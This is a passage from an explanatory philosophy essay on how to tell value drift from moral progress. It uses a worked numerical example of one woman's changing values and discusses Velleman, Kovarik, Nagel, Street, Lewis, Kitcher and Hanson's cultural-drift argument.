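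This restricts what people can say across communities. Velleman's main example is female circumcision, which he supposes the Kikuyu of Kenya permit and the Mbuti of the Congo reject. The two groups disagree in practice about how to treat young women, but there is no statement that one affirms and the other denies. A Westerner who abhors the custom has real reasons to abhor it, but cannot tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason to spare her daughter unless such a reason exists within the Kikuyu way of life. If the custom conflicts with other things the Kikuyu care about, an outsider can point this out to them. Velleman recommends having the conversation, but with humility, because it may end without common ground.

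Marta's friends from her student days are in a similar position. They can truly say that she once had reason to go abroad, but they can't say that she has reason to go now just because they would. If she still teaches her children that suffering matters wherever it happens, however, her friends can appeal to her present values and ask why she does nothing about suffering abroad.

Velleman adds that when reasons lead a community to change, where it ends up depends on where it began, so two communities may both change for good reasons and never converge. The same could be true of two people, or of one person who might have started adult life differently. This will appeal to anyone who thinks that Marta could have become any of several equally reasonable women at 40.

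The comparison with directions is weak because people north and south of Washington Square need opposite directions to reach the same place, whereas Marta at 20 and Marta at 40 want to go to different places. Velleman does supply something like a common destination, since he thinks that people in every community aim to make sense of one another, and that some ways of life serve this aim better than others. But Marta could be equally easy to understand at both ages and still want different jobs.

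It is also hard to say which community supplies Marta's frame. She belongs to a circle of old friends, a family and perhaps a church, whose values may conflict. Velleman admits that the assumption that everyone belongs to exactly one community is false, though useful.

Another common objection is that relativism leaves no room for moral progress. If slavery was permissible by American standards before the Civil War and impermissible by later ones, a relativist can seemingly report a change but not an improvement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist can reply that people were already arguing against slavery before the war, and that the country came to accept what its existing values implied. That reply won't fit every case. It would fit Marta if, at 20, she had already believed that parents should put their children first, but nothing in her weights at 20 suggests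 she did.

### A landscape that changes as people cross it

The LessWrong post *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, by Vojta Kovarik (2020), applies a similar idea to values that change over time. Kovarik imagines a space in which each point is a value system, meaning everything that a person, culture or machine uses to make decisions. Similar systems lie close together. A person at one point can rate all the others by asking which system they would adopt and keep if they could do so by pressing a button.

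The ratings can be written as a function *f*(*v*, *w*), which gives a number for how desirable value system *w* looks from value system *v*. For any one *v*, the numbers form a landscape with peaks and valleys. As someone's values change, *v* changes, and so does the landscape.

The first question about any shift in values is whether it gets the same verdict when judged by the old values as by the new ones. Kovarik gives two examples. Leela and Morty both eat meat and would like to be vegans, but Leela would be glad if she became one, while Morty would regret it. Marta's shift is a loss by her old values and a gain by her new ones. The remaining possibility is a shift that is bad by both, as when someone dreads becoming bitter, becomes bitter, and hates it.

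One way to put numbers into *f* is to let *f*(*v*, *w*) be the score, by weights *v*, of the job that a person with weights *w* would take. Using Marta's weight on strangers to stand for each set of values, this gives

- *f*(0.7, 0.7) = 7.6 and *f*(0.7, 0.3) = 4.5, as things look to her at 20,
- *f*(0.3, 0.7) = 4.4 and *f*(0.3, 0.3) = 6.5, as things look to her at 40.

This version of *f* guarantees self-endorsement, in that people never rate another value system above their own, because people who act on their own weights always pick the job that scores best by those weights. It therefore rules out Leela's case. She needs opinions about values themselves, such as a wish to be someone who cares more about animals, as well as opinions about what those values lead to.

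Kovarik defines value drift as a series of changes that each look neutral from close by but add up to a very significant one. Marta's change fits this almost perfectly if her weight on strangers falls by 0.02 a year. Judged by her weights at 20, she loses nothing in the step to 21, because she would take A with either set of weights. The same is true of every step until she is 31. The step to 32 switches her choice to B, which by her weights at 31 is worth 5.84 − 5.60 = 0.24 less than A. After that she takes B every year, so she loses nothing in the remaining steps.

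If Marta judges each step by the weights she has just before it, her total loss is 0.24. Judged by her weights at 20, it is 3.1. The two figures differ because the weights she judges by change along the way. For someone with weight *w* on strangers, A beats B by 13*w* − 6, which is 3.1 when *w* is 0.7 but close to zero by the time she switches. If her weight fell a little each month instead of once a year, the only step that involves a loss would have a loss of no more than about 0.02. So she could go from 0.7 to 0.3 without ever having much reason to resist the next step.

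This definition of drift doesn't imply that the change is bad, which is a point in its favour. But it still depends on a standpoint, because somebody has to judge the total change significant.

Kovarik's model can represent both the abolition of slavery and a case of brainwashing as shifts that people condemn beforehand and endorse afterwards. Kovarik acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why one is admirable and the other horrible. In reply to a comment, Kovarik also wrote that drift of this kind is certainly possible, but that this doesn't show that it is happening to us.

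### Gains, losses and units

Other people can use their own weights to judge Marta's move from A to B. Here are the verdicts of Marta at both ages and of two other observers.

| Observer's weight on strangers | Score of A | Score of B | Verdict on the move from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Marta at 20) | 7.6 | 4.5 | Loss of 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Loss of 0.5 |
| 6/13 | 5.69 | 5.69 | Neither |
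| 0.3 (Marta at 40) | 4.4 | 6.5 | Gain of 2.1 |

The third observer's indifference is no more objective than the other verdicts. A weight of 6/13 reflects a set of values as much as any other weight does, and it is neutral only between these two jobs. If option B had offered her family 9 units of good instead of 8, the same observer would have called the move a gain. But all four agree that Marta first chose A and later chose B.

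Suppose Marta has a friend whose weights change exactly as hers do. At 20, both think A is the right choice, and at 40, both think B is. Whenever the friend compares Marta's values with their own, they find no difference, so they may well say that Marta hasn't changed. The friend is like the train passenger, who sees the cup stay in the same place because the two are travelling together. Psychologists have run experiments on judges whose own standards shift.

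But suppose the friend keeps a diary and writes down each year which job Marta would take. The friend writes A until Marta is 31 and B from then on. If the passenger wrote down every minute how far away the cup was, the entries would never change, and that is all it means for the cup to be at rest in the passenger's frame. The friend's diary records a change in Marta even though there was never a gap between her and the friend. The friend had noticed only that the two of them never differed at any one time, which doesn't show that Marta stayed the same over time.

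The number used to express the size of a change also depends on the units, but changing units is different from changing standpoints. A car travelling at 50 miles an hour relative to the road is travelling at about 80 kilometres an hour in the same frame.

Suppose we count help to strangers in tens. Option A then yields 1 ten and option B yields 0.3 of a ten. For Marta's choices to stay the same, each ten must count ten times as much as a single unit did, so her weights at 20 become 7 for strangers and 0.3 for family. Dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, gives about 0.96 and 0.04. Her weights at 40 become 3 and 0.7, which the same division turns into about 0.81 and 0.19.

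| | Help counted singly | Help counted in tens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on strangers at 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Weight on strangers at 40 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Fall in that weight | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Loss by her values at 20 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| Gain by her values at 40 | 2.1 | 0.57 |

Marta would make the same choice between any two jobs under either system, but switching systems shrinks the fall in her weight on strangers from 0.40 to about 0.15. The loss by her early values is larger than the gain by her later ones when she counts singly but smaller when she counts in tens, so asking whether she lost more than she gained doesn't settle the matter.

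This causes trouble for one of the aims that Kovarik mentions. Some people might want humanity to end up with the values that score highest by their own standard, as long as those values are also stable, meaning that any small change from them scores lower by that same standard. Applying the first part to Marta means comparing *f*(0.7, 0.7) with *f*(0.3, 0.3). Her values at 20 score higher when counted singly, 7.6 to 6.5, but her values at 40 score higher when counted in tens, 1.76 to 1.04. The comparison means nothing until someone justifies a common scale for the two sets of values, and neither set provides one.

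Some measures of size avoid this defect. At 20, Marta would give up 7/3 units of good to her family for one more unit of help to strangers. At 40, she would give up only 3/7. Her rate of exchange has fallen by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. If she counts help to strangers in tens, the rates become 23.3 and 4.3, but the factor is still 5.4. A person who regrets the change and a person who welcomes it can calculate the same factor, as long as they both sort her concerns into strangers and family.

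### Where the comparison with motion breaks down

Norton says in *Philosophical Significance of the Special Theory of Relativity* that not everything is relative, even within physics, though people sometimes take Einstein to have shown otherwise. For example, observers in every frame agree on an object's rest length, which is its length as measured by someone moving with it. The mathematician Felix Klein thought "theory of invariants" would be a better name for relativity, after the quantities that stay the same in every frame, and Einstein agreed. Norton also warns that the relativity of some physical quantities has no real bearing on whether moral standards are relative. If they are, it must be for other reasons, such as those Harman and Velleman give.

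Still, rest length is a good model for a relative judgement about drift. "By Marta's values at 20, the move to B is a loss of 3.1" refers to one standpoint, but people at every standpoint can accept it, including Marta at 40, if they use the same units. A commenter on Kovarik's post made a similar point about the landscape, which seems to shift as a person crosses it but stays fixed if one draws the view from every *v* at once. Boghossian complained that anyone can agree with a relative moral claim, whatever they value, but that is an advantage for someone who wants to know what is real in drift.

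So a verdict of loss or gain varies with the standpoint unless the standpoint is named, and the figure of 0.40 varies with the units. Marta's reversed choice and the factor of 5.4 vary with neither. Value change differs most from motion in this respect. Galileo described a ship's cabin below decks, where passengers cannot tell from anything inside whether the ship is at anchor or sailing smoothly. Drops of water fall straight down in both cases, so it makes no sense to ask whether the ship is "really" moving, apart from its motion relative to something else. But offering Marta the two jobs again would show whether her values have changed, without reference to any outside standpoint. In this respect, her change is more like a sudden stop, which throws everyone on board forward and which observers on the shore can confirm.

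Frames of reference and sets of values also differ in how people use them. A physicist can work out a problem from the train, the ground or the Sun, choose whichever makes the calculation easiest, and translate the answer afterwards. No frame implies that it is better than the others, and the choice affects only how hard the calculation is. Marta can also do the sums for both sets of weights, and at 40 she can report accurately what she would have said at 20. But she can take only one of the jobs. When the aid organisation calls again, learning that A is better by one set of values and B by the other won't help her, because she still has to choose which set to act on, and she will probably make that choice using the values she has now.

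## The view that an independent standard separates drift from progress

Marta's choice would be easier if one of her two sets of weights were closer to the truth. The fifth answer to the puzzle is that one could be, because some things are worth caring about no matter who is judging. A change that brings someone closer to caring about these things as they deserve is progress, and a change that moves someone further from it is drift.

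Suppose the correct weight on strangers is 0.6. Marta starts at 0.7 and loses 0.02 a year, so she moves toward the correct weight until she is 25 and then away from it. At 0.6, A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.0, so she makes a mistake when she switches to B at 32. If the correct weight is 0.2 instead, B scores 7.0 and A scores 3.6. Every year of change is then an improvement, and her mistake was choosing A for the first twelve years. Her employment record and her friends' opinions are the same in both cases.

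Even if there were a correct weight, whether Marta moved closer to it could depend on the units. If it were 0.5, she would be equally far from it at 20, when her weight was 0.7, and at 40, when it was 0.3. But if we count help to strangers in tens, as before, her weights become about 0.96 and 0.81 and the correct weight becomes about 0.91, so she is about twice as far from it at 40. Her friends would therefore still need a scale to say at which age she was closer. They would not need one if the correct weight were below 0.3 or above 0.7, because she would then have moved towards it or away from it, respectively, on either count.

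### Nagel on slavery

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism about value as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Realists agree that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, they think he was depraved whatever anyone thinks about it, now or later.

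The philosopher Thomas Nagel applied realism to history in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023). Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, explains that Nagel thinks ethics, like science, has standards of good reasoning that do not depend on anyone's feelings or on social custom. Nagel does not believe in a separate realm where Justice and the Good exist.

Nagel thinks slavery was wrong before most people recognised it, just as salt was sodium chloride before any chemist knew it. According to Cottingham's *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, Nagel finds it hard to believe that the ancient Greeks could not have sensed "something sickening about slavery". On this view, abolishing slavery was moral progress and not only a change in preferences. If a later society brought slavery back, it would be getting worse even if everyone in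 it approved.

Nagel does not treat all moral truths this way. He argues that people before the modern era could not have grasped the reasons for a right to free expression, because they lacked the idea that a government's legitimacy might rest on consent. He also argues that no one could have conceived of rights that cross state borders before there was a system of states. In his view, these rights were not moral truths until people could make sense of them. Setiya asks why Nagel does not say instead that they were true all along, and that we can't blame people who lacked the concepts to see it.

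What counts as drift depends on whether the standard itself can change. A city might censor its poets for two thousand years without changing its values. If the right to free expression came into existence during that time, the city now falls short of a standard it once met. If the right existed from the start, the city was always in the wrong, and the only change is that it has become easier to blame.

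Cottingham presses Nagel on what makes moral truths true. Nagel answers that nothing does, and that they are "just true in themselves". Cottingham accepts that explanations have to stop somewhere but thinks this one stops too soon, so Nagel's realism risks becoming mere assertion. A realist can perhaps accept having no further explanation, since few people doubt arithmetic because they can't say what makes it true. It would be more damaging to realism if nobody could find out what the moral truths are. Nagel himself holds that people can't check their moral judgements from a standpoint outside morality, and can only reflect on them further.

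### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that evolution makes this problem severe. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have a reason to stay alive, that they should return favours, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, and so would have left few descendants.

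Natural selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly. It gave our ancestors simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, rather than beliefs about duties to children. People later built their considered judgements on these tendencies. They can also reflect on a tendency and reject it. Still, Street thinks that if we had evolved as lions did, with males inclined to kill offspring that were not their own, our considered judgements would also be very different.

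Realists have to say how the evolution of our values is related to the truths they believe in. If they say it is not related at all, then relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A few boats might arrive by luck, but most would not, and in the same way most of our judgements about value would probably be wrong.

Street answers the objection that people can steer their values by thinking critically about the ones they inherited. She argues that people can only assess some of their value judgements by means of others, so if the whole stock is unreliable, the judgements they use for checking are unreliable too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

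Realists could instead say that evolution led people towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise what they had reason to do were more likely to survive. Street calls this the *tracking account* and thinks it is bad science. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive because fire burns, but it is unclear what would happen to an animal that failed to notice a moral truth. Her rival explanation is that parents who felt called upon to look after their children did so, and more of those children lived. This works equally well whether or not parents really have such a duty. It also explains the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse, which the tracking account cannot easily explain if that tendency is a moral error.

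Marta's case is awkward for a realist. Between 20 and 40 she moved towards putting her family first, as natural selection pushes people to do. She may now feel certain that she has finally understood what matters, but Street's explanation predicts that certainty whether or not she is right. This removes a reason for trusting her feeling but doesn't show that she is wrong, so her friends would need some other reason to think that strangers matter more.

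Some realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), for example, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, instead concedes that the account is probably false. Skarsaune's reply starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad. Skarsaune considers what follows if this claim is true and what follows if it is false, but does not try to prove it.

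If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it, evolution has pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth without anyone having to detect moral truths. Natural selection made people enjoy food, sex, friendship and the welfare of their children, and people came to judge these things good because they enjoyed them. Since pleasure is good, these things really are good for them. If the claim is false, and agony is not usually bad for the person in agony, then most of our beliefs about value are wrong. But anyone would have to accept that, realist or not, so it is no special problem for realism.

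Skarsaune admits that other evolved tendencies may have misled people, but thinks they have a weaker hold. For example, Christian ethics rejects the urge to repay harm with harm, and many people reject favouritism towards their own group.

The reply works well for judgements about one's own pleasure and pain. It helps less with abolition, because it rests on a claim only about what is good or bad for the person who feels it. A slaveholder could agree that whipping is bad for the person whipped and still deny that this gave anyone else a reason to stop. Marta could likewise accept everything Skarsaune says about pleasure and still not know how to weigh strangers against her family. A realist needs a further argument that other people's pain matters to everyone, and evolution may well have distorted people's judgement on that question.

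### Lewis on what we would be disposed to value

Another approach is to look for the standard in human psychology, which avoids having to explain how anyone detects independent moral truths. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis used "valuing" narrowly, to mean desiring to desire something. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking in this sense. Nolan describes the ideal conditions as a kind of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person thoroughly imagines what the thing would be like.

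To apply this to Marta, we could ask what she would want to want if she had fully imagined both lives, including the clinic abroad and the evenings at home. If the answer is a weight of 0.5 on strangers at both 20 and 40, she has the same standard at both ages, and it comes from facts about her mind. But if the answer is 0.6 at 20 and 0.4 at 40, she has two standards again, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

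Lewis listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his theory had to answer. According to Nolan, the answer may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and in the extreme case someone who talks about value may be speaking only for himself. If so, when Marta talks about value at 20, she may not be speaking for herself at 40.

The theory also seems to make the standard change along with the people it applies to, the same difficulty that a brain injury raised for Marta's idealised values. Street finds this feature in a similar account by the philosopher Peter Railton. On that account, a long life stops being part of a woman's good once she would no longer want to want one if fully informed. Lewis thought his theory did not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if people's dispositions had been different, but he admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

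One remedy is to tie the definition to our present dispositions. Suppose people define a metre as the length of a certain metal bar today. If the bar expands tomorrow, it will be longer than a metre, but the length of a metre will not have changed. Similarly, people alive in 2026 could define "good" as whatever they, with their present dispositions, would value under ideal conditions. If their descendants in 2226 approved of slavery even after imagining it thoroughly, slavery still would not be good in this sense. The descendants would have drifted, which would be a psychological fact that anyone could in principle check.

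Philosophers call this move *rigidifying*, and Street points out that others can make it too. The descendants can define "good" by the dispositions they have in 2226. Then when people in 2026 say that slavery is not good and people in 2226 say that it is, both are right and they don't disagree, because they mean different things by the word. No standard independent of both groups settles whose sense of "good" is better.

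Rigidifying brings back the relativity of the previous section, except that Harman stated the frame openly, whereas rigidifying builds it into the meaning of a word. It makes "our descendants have drifted" true, but only in the way that "the move to B is a loss of 3.1" is true by Marta's values at 20. Slaveholders in 1800 could have used the same strategy to defend their own values against abolition.

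They might not have liked the result, because Lewis's definition refers to ideal conditions. A slaveholder who had fully imagined being sold away from his children might have found that he did not want to want slaves. If people from most times and places would reach the same view after imagining such things fully, Lewis's "we" could include nearly everyone, and it would matter little whose dispositions fixed the meaning of "good". Whether they would agree is a factual question about human beings that is hard to test.

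Some would not accept even universal agreement as an independent standard. Lewis held that people are right to ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, because "no such possibility exists". He challenged critics to describe in detail how something could be valuable without our being disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives the example of a person who cares about a spotlessly clean home but doubts that this is of great value. She also suggests that theology can supply the details Lewis asked for. A believer might think, for instance, that God's purposes are good even if no human being could ever warm to them. She concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though one could still defend his theory as a proposal to change it.

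The disagreement matters to anyone who worries that humanity as a whole might go wrong. Nagel can say that everybody might come to value the wrong things and still value them after the most careful reflection. On Lewis's theory, that worry makes sense only if "we" leaves out the people who have changed, or if its definition of value is tied to what people were like before the change.

### Kitcher on progress without a goal

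In *Moral Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2021) describes "progress from rather than progress to", which people achieve by overcoming the problems of their present situation. He thinks it is a mistake to look for an end goal. Similarly, a doctor can cure a patient's pneumonia without knowing what perfect health would be.

According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher rejects what he calls the "Discovery View", on which moral progress consists in finding truths that exist independently of minds. He regards morality as a social technology that our ancestors invented to extend people's limited ability to sympathise with others. Testini (2024) writes in the review *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress* that Kitcher dates the invention to the late Stone Age, when limited sympathy restricted cooperation and kept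 human groups small. Kitcher counts the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex relationships as improvements to the technology.

Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of Kitcher's method. Under these principles, a situation is problematic at first sight if a person or group resents that the accepted moral framework permits it. To test whether it really is a problem, people should imagine an *ideal conversation*, in which everyone with a stake is represented and the participants use the best available information and engage with one another sympathetically. A solution is justified if the participants would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one. The change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of further justified solutions.

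Enslaved people resented slavery, but slaveholders also resented abolition, so both meet the first condition. Resentment can therefore prompt an inquiry but can't settle it. The answer depends on the ideal conversation, in which slaveholders would have to listen with sympathy to the people they had enslaved, and it is hard to imagine the participants still accepting slavery after that.

Testini objects that the rules of the conversation already contain a moral judgement, that everyone has an equal right to take part. Many slaveholders denied this, and they might have accepted a conversation among free men and found that it revealed no problem. To explain why that was the wrong conversation, Kitcher has to say that enslaved people count, which is a judgement from an evaluative standpoint.

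Kitcher could answer that the function of morality supports his rules, because people invented morality to make themselves more responsive to one another. But the original purpose of an invention does not bind the people who use it later. Chemists first sold aspirin as a painkiller, and doctors who prescribe it to prevent blood clots are not misusing it. A society that used morality mainly to keep order would have changed its purpose, and we would need a further judgement to call that change a loss.

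Kitcher's view therefore still depends on an evaluative standpoint, but it requires much less than a complete list of correct values. People who disagree about religion, property and family life can agree to a rule of hearing everyone affected, and can then find that they can no longer defend some of their other values. The rule also gives anyone who accepts it a standard by which their own society can fall short.

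The method also covers cases where nobody complains. People sometimes accept a low position because they have absorbed the prejudices of their culture. Kitcher therefore wants societies to check from time to time whether they can justify the limits they place on what certain groups may aspire to be.

Kellogg doubts that conversation has contributed as much to progress as Kitcher hopes. In 1872 Virginia Louise Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis. The registrar refused, and she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. Women won the vote after decades of conflict, in which people's habits changed along with their arguments. This is a serious objection to Kitcher's advice on how to achieve progress, but a weaker one to his definition of it, because people can win a change by struggle that they would also have endorsed in an ideal conversation.

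The endless series of solutions in Kitcher's definition is more awkward. Nobody can observe it, so nobody can now be certain that abolition is progressive in his sense. People have to estimate what future participants would keep, using the values they have today.

### Why the past seems to lead to the present

When people look back over several centuries, they often see values gradually becoming more like their own. They would see the same pattern if values had wandered at random, so the pattern alone is not evidence of progress.

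Suppose a society's position on some question is a point on a line. In each generation the point moves one unit to the left or to the right, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Each step has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which means that its square averages 1. After two steps, *s*₁ and *s*₂, the squared distance from the starting point is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)² = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2*s*₁*s*₂.

The first two terms are always 1. The last is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so it averages 0, and the whole expression averages 2. With more steps, the products of different steps still average 0, so the expected squared distance after *k* steps is *k*. The typical distance is therefore √*k*.

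| Generations before today | Expected squared distance from today's values | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A historian who reads down the table will see people's views getting closer and closer to those of the historian's own time. Yet the coin tosses were not biased toward those views, and nobody in the story learned anything. A single path may not show this pattern so clearly. After 100 generations, for example, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the point is exactly where it began, and then those remote ancestors would seem surprisingly modern. If the historian averages over hundreds of unrelated questions, such exceptions mostly disappear.

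The calculation gives the same distances for the future. Values will typically be 5 units from today's in twenty-five generations and 10 units away in a hundred. So people who judge by their present values will tend to think that values improved until their own time and will get worse afterward. People halfway along the path would have seen the same pattern from their own position, and would have counted our values as part of the decline.

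This argument shows that growing similarity to the present is weak evidence of progress, because we should expect it whether or not moral history is random. It does not show that moral history is random. Even a more careful measure could have this weakness. *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress* (2017) develops an index of moral progress, based on a conception of progress meant to be compatible with various views about the nature of morality. If the items in such an index were chosen because they matter to people today, earlier societies would tend to score badly even if values had changed at random.

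Realists could look for signs that values have moved in a consistent direction. If the point moved one unit to the right each generation, it would have been 100 units away 100 generations ago, rather than 10. But a steady direction is not necessarily the right one, since a steady wind can carry Street's boat away from Bermuda. Growing wealth, for instance, might push values one way for centuries whether or not the result was an improvement.

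Agreement between separate societies would be better evidence. Two societies that start from the same values and then wander independently for 100 generations will typically end up about 14 units apart, because 200 random steps separate them. Each will see their common ancestors about 10 units away and conclude that history has been moving towards its own values. If the two societies ended up close together, something must have drawn them to similar values, and the truth would be one candidate. The societies would have to be independent, however. Almost all governments now condemn slavery, but they did not reach that position separately. Britain, for example, used its navy and treaties to suppress the slave trade.

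Scientists face a version of the same problem, since past theories also look like steps towards present ones. They can answer it by testing theories against things that do not depend on what scientists currently believe. A chemist who doubts that salt contains sodium can separate salt into its elements and check. Nagel's realist cannot run such an experiment, and so needs evidence about slavery that does not come from people who already share today's view of it.

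Some of that evidence comes from the past. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reported in the *Politics* that other people thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust. His report supports Nagel's claim that the Greeks could have known better. Enslaved people also ran away and rebelled in many societies long before abolition. These objections do not depend on today's values, and they would be in the historical record even if slavery had never ended.

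A realist must still explain why these witnesses deserve more trust than the slaveholders who disagreed with them. The slaveholders were making money from slavery, and people tend to judge badly when their income depends on the answer. The enslaved had an interest in the outcome too, but they knew from experience what slavery was like, which most slaveholders did not. These are ordinary reasons for trusting one witness over another, and a person can accept them without already opposing slavery. They support the witnesses' account of what slavery did to people, but the realist still has to show that everyone had a reason to care.

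## The view that drift is change with a certain kind of cause

According to the sixth answer to the puzzle, whether Marta's values drifted depends on how they changed, not on whether they got better or worse. "Drift" names a kind of cause, much as "drowning" does. A coroner who writes that a man drowned has ruled out poison, but has not said whether the death was a tragedy. Biologists have used "drift" in this way for almost a century.

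### Drift among snails

The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* can have a pink, yellow or brown shell. Yellow is the most common colour in some populations and brown in others, and biologists have argued since the 1950s about why. One possible explanation is natural selection. For example, birds might spot yellow shells more easily on dark ground. Another possible explanation is genetic drift, in which the mix of colours changes by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares drift to drawing coloured balls from an urn while blindfolded. A large sample will have roughly the same mix of colours as the urn, but a small one may not. Selection is like drawing without the blindfold and picking by colour.

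Suppose ten snails live under a hedge, five yellow and five brown, and ten offspring replace them. Each offspring takes its colour from one adult, and every adult is equally likely to be the one. The chance of getting exactly five yellow offspring is only about 25 per cent, and the chance that one colour ends up with seven or more is about 34 per cent. If *p* is the share of yellow snails and *N* is the number of offspring, the typical change in that share over one generation is

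√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

This is about 0.16 for ten snails and 0.016 for a thousand. One colour will eventually disappear by chance among the snails under the hedge, but nobody would say that the snails had become worse.

Now suppose that birds make yellow snails half as likely as brown ones to become parents. On average, 3.3 of the ten offspring will be yellow. The chance of exactly three is about 26 per cent with the birds and 12 per cent without them, so a naturalist who counts three yellow shells can't be confident that birds were responsible. Yellow also has an 8 per cent chance of becoming more common despite the birds.

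The philosopher John Beatty thought that unlikely results like this last one made it hard to tell selection from drift. Roberta Millstein, another philosopher of biology, replied that the two words should refer to processes, not outcomes. On her view, if shell colour affected which snails bred, selection occurred, even if the result was unlikely. She also pointed out that chance can produce the same ups and downs as selection in a changing environment. Brandon (2005), in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, objects that a distinction based only on processes leaves the vast majority of real cases uncategorised. Changes in values may be at least as hard to sort, since a chance friendship and a good argument can influence someone in the same week.

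Still, something close to genetic drift could happen to Marta. Suppose she moves to a city where half the people put strangers first, and she makes friends with ten neighbours. There is a 17 per cent chance that no more than three of the ten put strangers first. If that happens and she gradually adopts the outlook of most of her friends, her values will have changed partly through the luck of where she found a flat. If she had picked her friends because they put family first, the change would have depended much less on luck. An observer can tell these two histories apart without deciding which outlook is better.

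### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson applies the idea to whole societies. His argument in *Our Big Oops* has five steps:

1. Humans owe their success to copying one another's behaviour, because groups with useful habits outlast groups with harmful ones.
2. This process needs many different cultures and strong selection among them, relative to how fast cultures and their surroundings change. Similarly, a driver can stay on a winding road only if the car isn't going too fast for the steering.
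3. Three hundred years ago, these conditions held. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all slow to change. War, famine and disease were frequent, and neighbours quickly replaced any culture that went astray.
4. The conditions no longer hold. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, activists change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival, a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures hardly ever die.
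5. Shared norms are therefore probably becoming maladaptive, which means that groups with these norms are less likely to last.

Hanson makes an exception for technology and business methods, because people can easily try out new ones. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, and his main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, would then dominate within a few centuries. A group of half a million growing at this rate would pass eight billion after 280 years.

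In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson describes one way chance could affect how values change. Modern people tend to inherit abstract ideals rather than specific rituals, and have to infer these ideals from what others do. If a million children learn about generosity from their own grandparents, some will form an idea of it that is too strict and others one that is too lax, and the errors will largely cancel out. If they all learn about it from the same film, they may all make the same mistake.

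But much of what Hanson calls drift is not random. He thinks people are also sliding back towards laziness and selfishness, which earlier cultures had restrained, and towards the habits of foragers, with more travel and leisure and less work and religion. A biologist would not call this drift, because it has a direction. Mathematicians who study random processes, however, use "drift" for the part that has a direction. In both of Hanson's kinds of drift, selection among cultures is too weak to correct the change.

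In *The demographic transition revisited* (2024), a reply to another of Hanson's essays, *Beware Cultural Drift*, a blogger argues that falling fertility isn't drift and attributes it instead to selection among memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Time and money spent on learning and spreading memes can't be spent on raising children. A meme that left its holders childless would soon have died out when people got most of their memes from their parents, but it can flourish now that they get most of them from outside the family.

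Suppose 100 people in a community of 1,000 have an absorbing habit. The other 900 have one child each on average, while those with the habit have half a child. Each person with the habit passes it on to all their own children and to one child from another family. In the next generation, 150 of 950 people have the habit, and in the one after, 225 of 875. The community is shrinking, but the habit is spreading because of what it does to the people who have it. By Millstein's definition, this resembles selection, but among habits rather than snails.

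This is a good objection to Hanson's use of the word, but the community is shrinking whatever we call the cause. The objection also shows that one history can involve both selection among habits and a failure of selection among communities. Neither description depends on whether the habit is worth having.

Some of Hanson's other forecasts are less secure. His claim about innovation relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson, notes that Jones said the results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people, but doubts it will arrive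 within 50 to 100 years. That timeline already looks too pessimistic.

### Whether "adaptive" is a neutral standard

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more serious objection by asking from whose perspective drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal culture because they have more children, a fitter culture will displace a less fit one. Hanson says this kind of selection used to keep human cultures adaptive. Yet he describes the Amish case as a loss, because the world would become less liberal and people would throw away much of what is precious in our civilisation. According to the post, these worries come from within our own culture, and Hanson could state them without any theory of cultural evolution.

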